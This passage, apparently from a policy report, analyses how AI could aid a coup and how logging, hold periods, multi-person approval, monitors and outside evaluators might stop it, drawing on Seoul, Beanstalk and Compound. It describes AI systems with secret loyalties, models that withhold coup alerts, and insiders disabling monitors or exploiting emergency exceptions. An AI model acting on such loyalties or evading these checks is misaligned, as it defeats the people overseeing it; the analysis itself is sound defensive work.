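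### Could AI replace the people who refuse?

In Forethought's scenarios, machines loyal to one person would replace soldiers like those who hesitated in Moscow and Seoul, and would carry out orders to attack a crowd without reluctance. Forethought also expects strikes and civil disobedience to lose much of their force if a ruler can replace strikers with AI workers, and officials who refuse illegal instructions with AI systems that comply.

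Davidson thinks a plotter could seize power with only 10% of military AI systems secretly loyal, if the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis. Soldiers' inaction helped defeat the coup in Seoul because Yoon needed them to clear the chamber. In Davidson's example, inaction helps the plotter, because the loyal 10% can do the job and only the other systems could stop them. Designing military AI to stay out of political disputes could therefore be a mistake. Forethought would rather train it to follow the law and refuse to take part in coups, although it is hard to specify which orders are legal.

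Plotters could also use AI to interfere with what people believe about one another, as when the plotters in Forethought's scenario hack the officers' AI adviser. Plotters don't have to silence anyone if nobody trusts what they hear. Erdoğan's video call worked partly because viewers believed they were seeing him. AI can now generate convincing video, so plotters could broadcast a false surrender or dismiss a real appeal as fake.

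Autocrats already interfere with communication by simpler means. Persuasion's *Why Authoritarians Fear Common Knowledge* cites figures from the political scientist Erica Chenoweth showing that 51% of nonviolent resistance movements succeeded in the second half of the twentieth century, against 25% of violent ones. The success rate of nonviolent movements has fallen over the past two decades, partly because governments have learned to disrupt them, often by restricting social media. Most of these movements last much longer than a coup, so a short blackout might be even more useful to plotters who need only a night.

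To prepare for this, officers could agree to confirm orders in person or over lines that no AI system manages, and legislators could choose a second meeting place. The vote in Seoul was hard to fake because 190 people were in one room and could see one another.

In 2026, however, plotters still need people. No army has replaced most of its soldiers, and Forethought itself wrote in April 2025 that AI was still too limited to give much help with a coup. A plotter who controlled every chatbot in a defence ministry would need human soldiers to hold the streets around it. AI systems also depend on technicians to replace faulty equipment, engineers to keep the cooling running, and power companies to supply electricity.

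Data-centre technicians have less leverage over a fast coup than soldiers do. An attack stops at once if soldiers refuse to move, but if technicians walk out, the computers keep running, perhaps for days, until enough of them fail. To stop a seizure that takes hours, someone would have to shut the machines down on purpose. A few people with the right access could do that, but they would have to be sure enough of what was happening to switch off a system that hospitals and ministries may be using.

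A new ruler needs far more cooperation to govern for months or years than to seize power. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that returned power to a more democratic one after much of society became dissatisfied with its rule. Advanced robots and AI officials might one day let a ruler ignore such dissatisfaction. Until then, a successful coup could still be reversed, and a published log could help people organise afterwards even if it came too late to prevent the coup.

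### Who could respond, and how quickly?

The next table lists what defenders could do during a seizure that uses AI, and how quickly. The times are counted from when the person giving the order has decided to act. All are estimates except the time for the legislative vote, which comes from South Korea.

| Response | Who could order it | How quickly it could take effect | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
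| Suspending credentials | The AI company's security staff or executives | Minutes | The plotter gives orders to the staff or has a copy of the weights |
| Shutting down computers | The AI company, or the cloud provider that owns them | Minutes to hours | The model also runs elsewhere |
| Cutting the electricity | The power company or the government | Minutes, or a day or more if the site has generators | The plotter has fuel, or guards at the substation |
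| Warning the public | Employees, journalists or legislators | Minutes to hours | A communications blackout, or doubts that the warning is real |
| Ordering loyal forces to intervene | The head of government or senior commanders | Hours | The plotter is the head of government |
| Refusing orders | Individual soldiers, police officers and officials | Immediately | Machines that obey, or fear that nobody else will refuse |
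| Voting to end emergency powers | The legislature | About 2 hours and 40 minutes | A blockade, or a law that gives the legislature no such power |
| Removing the leader from office | The legislature and the courts | Days to months | The leader ignores the ruling |

The first three responses are useful only while the plotter still needs the model. They would help most against an executive who was using AI to hack military systems, especially before the attack had finished. If the machines already had the plotter's orders and ran on their own computers, closing an account at the AI company would be too late to stop them.

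Staff may also be slow to decide. OpenAI's staff took five and a half hours to halt their tests in July 2026, although nobody powerful was trying to stop them. If the plotter is their chief executive, staff would have to disobey their boss and might each wait for colleagues to go first, which is the same coordination problem that army officers face. A cloud provider could be a better choice for an emergency shutdown because its staff don't work for the plotter, but they might know little about what the customer was doing.

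How quickly a vote can end emergency rule depends on the constitution. In the United States, Congress can end a national emergency with a joint resolution, but a president trying to seize power would presumably veto it, and overriding the veto takes two-thirds of both houses. Members of Congress could still meet and condemn a coup within hours, which might encourage soldiers to refuse orders, but they couldn't give the clear legal answer that the Assembly gave in Seoul.

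Removal from office is slower still. South Korea's Assembly impeached Yoon 11 days after he declared martial law. The Constitutional Court dismissed him 111 days after that (Hong, *South Korea's Presidential Impeachment Decision Is Worth Reading*). The Assembly had already ended the emergency by then, but if stopping a coup had depended on the court, the plotters would have had four months to succeed.

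In the earlier example, a president drafts the orders on a logged model six hours before the seizure becomes irreversible. Suppose a reviewer notices the entry after 30 minutes and takes an hour to confirm what it means, and getting the news to legislators takes another 30 minutes. If the legislators then assemble and vote as fast as South Korea's did, the vote comes 4 hours and 39 minutes after the entry, with 81 minutes to spare. If confirmation takes three hours instead of one, the vote comes 39 minutes too late.

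Even the faster version probably assumes too much. South Korean legislators rushed to the Assembly because their president had declared martial law on live television. They would have had more reason to hesitate over a log entry describing a draft order, particularly if the president's office said the order was part of an exercise.

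## Would publication or approval before use solve the problem?

In the slower version of the last example, a president used an AI model to draft the orders for a coup and finished 39 minutes before the legislature could vote. If the president had been unable to use the model until someone had seen the request, the same reviewers might have been in time. The table compares four rules that require publication or approval before use.

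| Rule | Delay it removes | Delay it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of logging before access opens | Publication | Noticing, confirmation and response |
| Hold period after publication | Publication, and reviewers get a head start as long as the hold | Whatever part of the other three outlasts the hold |
| Approval by several people | Publication and noticing, and also response if they refuse | Confirmation, which they have to complete before they decide |
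| Live observation by outsiders | Publication and much of noticing | Confirmation, and also response unless the observers can stop the session |

None of these rules works unless something, such as the server that runs the model, refuses any use that isn't in the log.

### Certificates that carry proof of logging

Merkle Tree Certificates would replace the promise in an SCT with proof that the entry is already in a log. Engineers from Google, Apple, Cloudflare and elsewhere are developing them at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards. *Merkle Tree Certificates* (Benjamin, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), a draft from July, describes the process.

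The certificate authority first checks that the applicant controls the domain, then adds an entry to its own log. Next it signs a checkpoint, which fixes the contents of the whole log at that moment, and sends the new state of the log to outside organisations called cosigners. The cosigners check that the authority has only added entries, then sign as well. The authority can assemble the certificate only after this. The certificate contains the entry's information, the hashes that connect the entry to the signed tree, and the signatures. A browser recomputes the tree's hash from these and rejects the certificate if too few of the cosigners it trusts have signed the result.

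One round of signatures covers a whole batch of certificates. In an example in the draft, an authority issues 4.4 million certificates an hour and makes a checkpoint every two seconds. Each batch holds about 2,500 certificates, and each certificate needs only 12 hashes, or 384 bytes, to prove that it is in the tree. At that rate, a site might wait a few seconds for its certificate instead of the day that CT's designers feared, though the draft sets no limit on the wait.

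The type of cosigner determines whether anyone can read the entry by then. Some cosigners only check that the log is consistent, so a dishonest authority could log an entry and refuse to show it. Monitors would see that an entry was missing, and browser makers could block it by its number. Other cosigners, called mirrors, keep a copy of the log. If browsers require a mirror's signature, a certificate can't work until a copy of its entry exists outside the authority's control.

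Google has begun testing the design with Cloudflare. Google's *Cultivating a robust and efficient quantum-safe HTTPS* (2026) explains that an ordinary certificate backs up every test connection, in case the new kind fails.

The new design nearly eliminates the publication delay, but a monitor has only seconds to read the entry before the certificate works. Benjamin and colleagues acknowledge that an authority can still issue an unauthorised certificate, and promise only that browsers will reject it or monitors will be able to see it. They discuss log policies that would give monitors six months to look. If Fina had used this system for its 1.1.1.1 certificates, each would have been public just before it worked, but Cloudflare could still have taken 101 days to recognise the oldest of the three.

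An AI company could copy the design by giving access to an unguarded model only after an auditor and a legislative committee had each signed for a copy of the request. The copies could stay confidential, since the draft allows private logs. An executive could no longer delay or delete the entry. But while a certificate is complete when the authority logs it, a session with a model has not yet begun, so the entry can record who wants access and why but not what they will type. A plotter who gave a false purpose, such as "testing our defences", would still get a valid proof of logging.

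### How long a hold would need to be

A hold period gives reviewers time to read the request. It lengthens the action window, because the plotter has already left a log entry but can't use the model yet. If the hold lasts for a time *H*, defenders can stop the seizure if

publication + noticing + confirmation + response < *H* + action window,

where the action window is the time the plot would take without a hold.

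If the log publishes entries immediately, the 13-day process in the earlier example takes 12 days. A hold of more than one day would then be long enough to stop an eleven-day plot, but stopping a six-hour plot would require a hold of almost twelve days. A plot that needs several permissions one after another would face several holds, but a plotter who knows which permissions they will need can request them all at the same time.

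A hold wouldn't have helped against the president in the last example, because any public chatbot can draft an order, and no company would make millions of users wait a day for ordinary text. Holds are practical only for rarer uses, such as running a model without safeguards or starting a large training run.

No AI company appears to have tried a public hold of this kind, but some organisations that run on blockchains have. A decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO) lets people who own its tokens vote on how to change its software or spend its money. In many DAOs, the software carries out the result automatically, and no manager can shorten a waiting period written into the code. Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues examined 48 DAOs on the Ethereum blockchain in *On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (2026). Of the 24 that vote on the blockchain itself,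 nine have no wait between approving a proposal and carrying it out, and the others wait between one and three days.

### Beanstalk's 24 hours

Beanstalk was a DAO that issued a digital currency meant to stay worth one dollar. *Explained*, by the blockchain security firm Halborn, describes an emergency procedure that let a two-thirds majority approve a proposal after 24 hours, skipping the standard process. According to *Balancing Security and Liquidity* (2025), the procedure was meant for quick repairs and adjustments in volatile periods.

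In April 2022 an attacker deposited enough tokens to submit a malicious proposal to Beanstalk. Nobody stopped it during the 24-hour wait. On 17 April the attacker took out a flash loan, which the borrower must repay within the same blockchain transaction. *SoK* (2024), a survey of attacks on DAOs, puts the loan at about $1 billion. New tokens carried full voting rights immediately, so the loan gave the attacker about 80% of the votes. In a single transaction, the attacker borrowed the money, voted, triggered the emergency procedure, emptied Beanstalk's funds and repaid the loan.

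Beanstalk lost about $182 million. CertiK's *Revisiting Beanstalk Farms Exploit* estimates the attacker's profit at $76 million, and Halborn gives the same figure. *Balancing Security and Liquidity* reports that the attacker got the whole $182 million, but the lower figure is more credible because the two security firms distinguish Beanstalk's loss from the attacker's profit.

Anyone could have looked at the proposal during those 24 hours, but even a careful reader would have seen only a charitable donation proposed by someone with little voting power. *The Vulnerable Nature of Decentralized Governance in DeFi* (2023) reports that the proposal looked like a donation to Ukraine and that the attacker had used a technical device to hide what the code would do. According to *Balancing Security and Liquidity*, the attacker put the malicious program on the blockchain only during the final transaction.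 The borrowed votes didn't exist before then either.

The wait started before the attacker had supplied the parts that made the proposal dangerous. A hold on AI access could fail in the same way if a user could change the request after reviewers had read it. The request would need to specify the model, its tools, the amount of compute and the people involved, and any change should restart the wait. Forethought recommends storing a hash of a model's weights in several safe places after training, so that people can check for tampering. If the request included this hash, the server could refuse to run any other version.

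Beanstalk's earlier audit may have had a similar gap. Blockworks' *Algo Stablecoin Protocol Beanstalk Cut Down by Governance Hijack* reports that the auditor, Omniscia, said the exploited code differed from the code it had checked. Beanstalk's developers disputed Omniscia's account.

### Compound's Proposal 289

Compound, a lending system governed by a DAO, had longer waits and a better outcome. According to its documentation, a proposal goes through two days of review and three days of voting, then waits two more days before taking effect if approved, for a total of at least a week.

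In July 2024 a trader known as Humpy and a group called the Golden Boys asked for 499,000 COMP, Compound's voting token, to put into an investment product the group had designed. The tokens were worth about $24 million. Two earlier attempts had failed (CoinDesk, *COMP Down 6.7% after Supposed 'Governance Attack' on Compound DAO*, 2024). The third, Proposal 289, appeared on 24 July (Tally, *Trust Setup for DAO investment into GoldCOMP*, 2024). It passed on Sunday 28 July by 682,191 votes to 633,636 (The Block, *$24 million Compound Finance proposal passed by whale over DAO objections*).

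Pahari and colleagues found that 29 blockchain addresses had gathered more than 680,000 tokens over the previous four months, partly by borrowing them from Compound itself. Anyone could have traced this on the public blockchain, yet people on Compound's forum suspected that the group held only about 325,000. More than four-fifths of the votes in favour arrived between 34 and 8 minutes before voting closed, so opponents had almost no time to respond. Pahari and colleagues think many voters had stopped paying attention because they expected the third attempt to fail like the first two.

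Opponents then had two days before the proposal could take effect. This time they knew exactly what was coming, but they had no direct way to stop it. Under the documented rules, the proposer could cancel the proposal, but others could do so only if the proposer's voting power fell below 25,000 tokens. Opponents put forward Proposal 290 to change who controlled the contract that carries out approved proposals. On 29 July, voting on it was still a day away and would have been followed by three days of voting and two days of waiting, so Proposal 289 could have taken effect several days earlier.

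The two sides negotiated instead. Unchained's *Compound Governance Attackers Agree to Cancel Proposal in Exchange for Staking Product* reports that the Golden Boys agreed to withdraw their proposal, and Tally lists it as cancelled. The Block's *Compound reaches truce with crypto whale Humpy after controversial vote* reports that Compound's side offered in return a new product for COMP holders, designed partly to suit Humpy. Humpy had denied any attempt at theft and said the arrangement made it impossible to divert the funds.

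The hold kept the $24 million in place, but the defenders' formal response took longer than the hold, so they had to make a deal. A coup plotter might not accept a deal, or might demand something no government could give. In a DAO, the wait also lets users who dislike a decision withdraw their money before it takes effect, but citizens have no comparable exit when someone is about to seize their government.

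A few DAOs have rules against last-minute surprises. On the last day of voting, Lido accepts only votes against a proposal, and three others extend voting by two days if a proposal reaches the required number of votes late. An AI company could similarly extend a hold if new information arrived near its end.

### Approval by several people

When a hold ends, access opens unless someone has objected, while an approval rule keeps it closed until someone agrees. Beanstalk's attacker benefited from a day in which nobody intervened, but a plotter who needs permission gains nothing if the approvers fail to respond.

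Pahari and colleagues' evidence supports giving someone the power to block a proposal. They identified ten attempts to take over a DAO by acquiring tokens. Five failed, and in each of those a trusted party could veto the proposal or decline to carry it out. The attack on Yuan Finance succeeded because whoever held the veto didn't use it. If the other four DAOs had no such protection, as Pahari and colleagues seem to imply, then five of the six attacks on protected DAOs failed and all four on unprotected ones succeeded. Ten cases are too few to prove much, and attackers may choose DAOs that are weak in other ways too. Compound gave someone a veto after Proposal 289.

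Forethought suggests requiring several people to approve access to models that lack safeguards. The approvers have to read the request, so it can't sit unnoticed in a log. But a plausible cover story could still fool them all.

Who chooses the approvers also matters. Suspicious requests are more likely to succeed when the plotter can keep asking until enough people agree. If five managers each have an independent 30% chance of approving a doubtful request, and any two can grant access, the request succeeds 9% of the time when the company picks two at random and accepts their answer, but 47% of the time when the plotter can ask all five. The company should therefore assign the approvers and show each refusal to anyone who considers the request later.

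These figures assume that the managers decide independently. If all five owe their jobs to the plotter, adding a sixth won't help much, so at least one approver should work elsewhere. Forethought proposes contracts that let both the government and the AI company veto particularly dangerous projects. For military AI, it suggests that orders might need several senior officials to agree, possibly with a veto for a judge, whom a president trying to misuse the system couldn't dismiss.

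Requiring approval to use unguarded models also leaves a gap, because an insider who is refused access might make one by fine-tuning, which means training a model further on new material. Technical staff often do this in ordinary research, and Forethought warns that any fine-tuning could produce a model that ignores its original rules. The company would have to control fine-tuning too, but requiring three signatures for every small experiment would nearly halt research. It might require approval only for runs that use the most capable models, and have separate teams control the different stages of development, as Forethought recommends.

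### Refusals, alerts and outside observers

A refusal by the model itself is the fastest possible response. If it works, it stops the request before any harm is done, without waiting for a person. Forethought wants developers to train models to refuse requests to help with coups, bypass a company's security or give other models secret loyalties. But models without such safeguards don't refuse, and Forethought acknowledges that training models to withstand determined users is still difficult.

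Real-time monitoring can cover sessions in which the model would comply. A separate system reads the exchange and blocks anything that looks dangerous. Banerjee and Aarne recommend it because developers may never be certain that nobody has tampered with a model, but they also consider it significantly underdeveloped. The insider may also be able to switch it off.

Forethought proposes that AI systems alert independent outsiders if someone asks for help with a coup. An alert could reach a legislator within seconds, even if every employee was too afraid of the chief executive to report the request. The legislator would still have to find out whether the user was a plotter, a novelist or an officer running an exercise. A careful plotter could divide the work into requests that each look harmless, and a model with a secret loyalty to the plotter wouldn't send the alert. The company's network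 could also block the alert. To guard against that, the system could send outsiders a signal every few minutes, so they would notice if the signals stopped.

Human observers could exercise more judgement. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, committing his company to accept embedded evaluators, who are outside experts stationed within it. ANI, an Indian news agency, reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged to do the same. By early October, neither company appeared to have announced that any evaluators had started work, so there was no record by which to judge the evaluators.

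Whether such evaluators could catch a plot would depend on their hours, what they could see and what they were allowed to do. An evaluator who works 40 hours a week is present for 24% of the week. OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face's systems at 9:38 p.m. California time on a Friday, when most evaluators would have gone home. Keeping one evaluator on duty at all times takes more than four full-time people. Even then, the evaluator on duty couldn't read 1,000 sessions a day and would have to rely on automatic alarms, some of which would be false.

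Evaluators might also have accepted the innocent explanation that satisfied OpenAI's on-call staff in June. Unlike employees, though, they can disagree without risking their careers at the company. To act quickly when they disagree, they would need permission to suspend a session or call a government agency without first asking an executive. The company that invited them in might also ask them to leave. If its agreement with them required it to notify legislators immediately whenever it removed an evaluator, the removal would warn legislators that something might be wrong.

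### What the rules would cost

Holds could slow research a lot. If a team's experiments each take a day and each depends on the results of the last, a one-day hold halves the team's speed and a three-day hold cuts it to a quarter. Approval could be faster if someone is always available to decide, but approvers need to understand the work, and people who do are usually busy with their own research.

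A company slowed to half its speed will look for exemptions. Forethought warns that rules which reduce productivity too much are harder to introduce and easier for a leader seeking power to remove. A narrow hold that lasts for years may therefore protect more than a broad one that the company soon abandons.

Secrecy is also harder to keep when publication comes first, because competitors can learn about a company's experiments before it runs them rather than afterwards. Worse, if a company announces on Monday that it will search a bank's software for flaws on Thursday, attackers have three days to look for the same flaws. Such requests would have to go to a small group in confidence, which leaves fewer people to notice a suspicious one.

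The search for flaws in the bank's software may also be too urgent to wait until Thursday. If criminals are already inside the bank's systems, holding back the best defensive tool for three days could do more damage than the misuse the hold was meant to prevent. Almost any practical rule would therefore need an emergency exception.

### An exception that a plotter could use

A company might require a three-day hold before anyone can use its unguarded hacking model. In an emergency, the chief executive could waive the hold for 24 hours if one deputy agreed.

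At 2 a.m. a real intruder breaks into the company's network. The chief executive, who has been waiting for an excuse, declares an emergency, and the deputy signs. The model becomes available at 2:05. An outside reviewer receives the log entry at once, reads it at 2:35, spends an hour confirming that the intruder is real, and ends her review. Meanwhile, the chief executive uses the model to break into military systems. This takes six hours and is finished at 8:05, 18 hours before the exception expires.

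The reviewer did her job, but she checked only whether the emergency was real. It was, but the model was being used for something unrelated. To discover that, she would have had to watch what the model was doing.

Technical limits would have been more reliable than her judgement. If the exception had allowed the model to reach only the company's own network, the staff could still have fought the intruder, but the chief executive couldn't have attacked the army. Such a limit wouldn't suit a company that defends hundreds of customers, because its model would need access to all their systems.

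The exception could also be shorter. If it lasted two hours, a six-hour attack would need two renewals, and the company could require an outsider to approve each one. If the outsider had a 40% chance of refusing a dishonest renewal each time, and the two decisions were independent, the plotter would get both renewals only 36% of the time. But a genuine defender would need the same approvals, and a mistaken refusal might leave a hospital unprotected.

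Requiring more signatures in exchange for a shorter wait is less promising. Beanstalk's emergency procedure required two-thirds of the votes, and an attacker met that threshold with borrowed votes. A chief executive who appoints the deputies can probably get the required signatures from them. A head of state could even create the emergency, like the leader in Forethought's scenario who secretly orders a cyberattack and blames another country.

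Companies could make exceptions rarer by approving a defence team in advance, along with the systems it may enter and the tools it may use. The team could then start work immediately. Forethought wants several people, with help from AI, to watch such work closely.

Some emergency powers can be safe to use without a waiting period. Compound's rules allow a "Pause Guardian" to switch off functions such as borrowing if someone discovers a flaw. It can't switch them on again, and it can't stop users from repaying loans or withdrawing their money. An AI company could likewise let any of several people suspend access to a model immediately, but require the full procedure to restore it. A plotter would gain much less from that power than from the power to grant access, although they might still use it to shut down the defenders' models during the coup.
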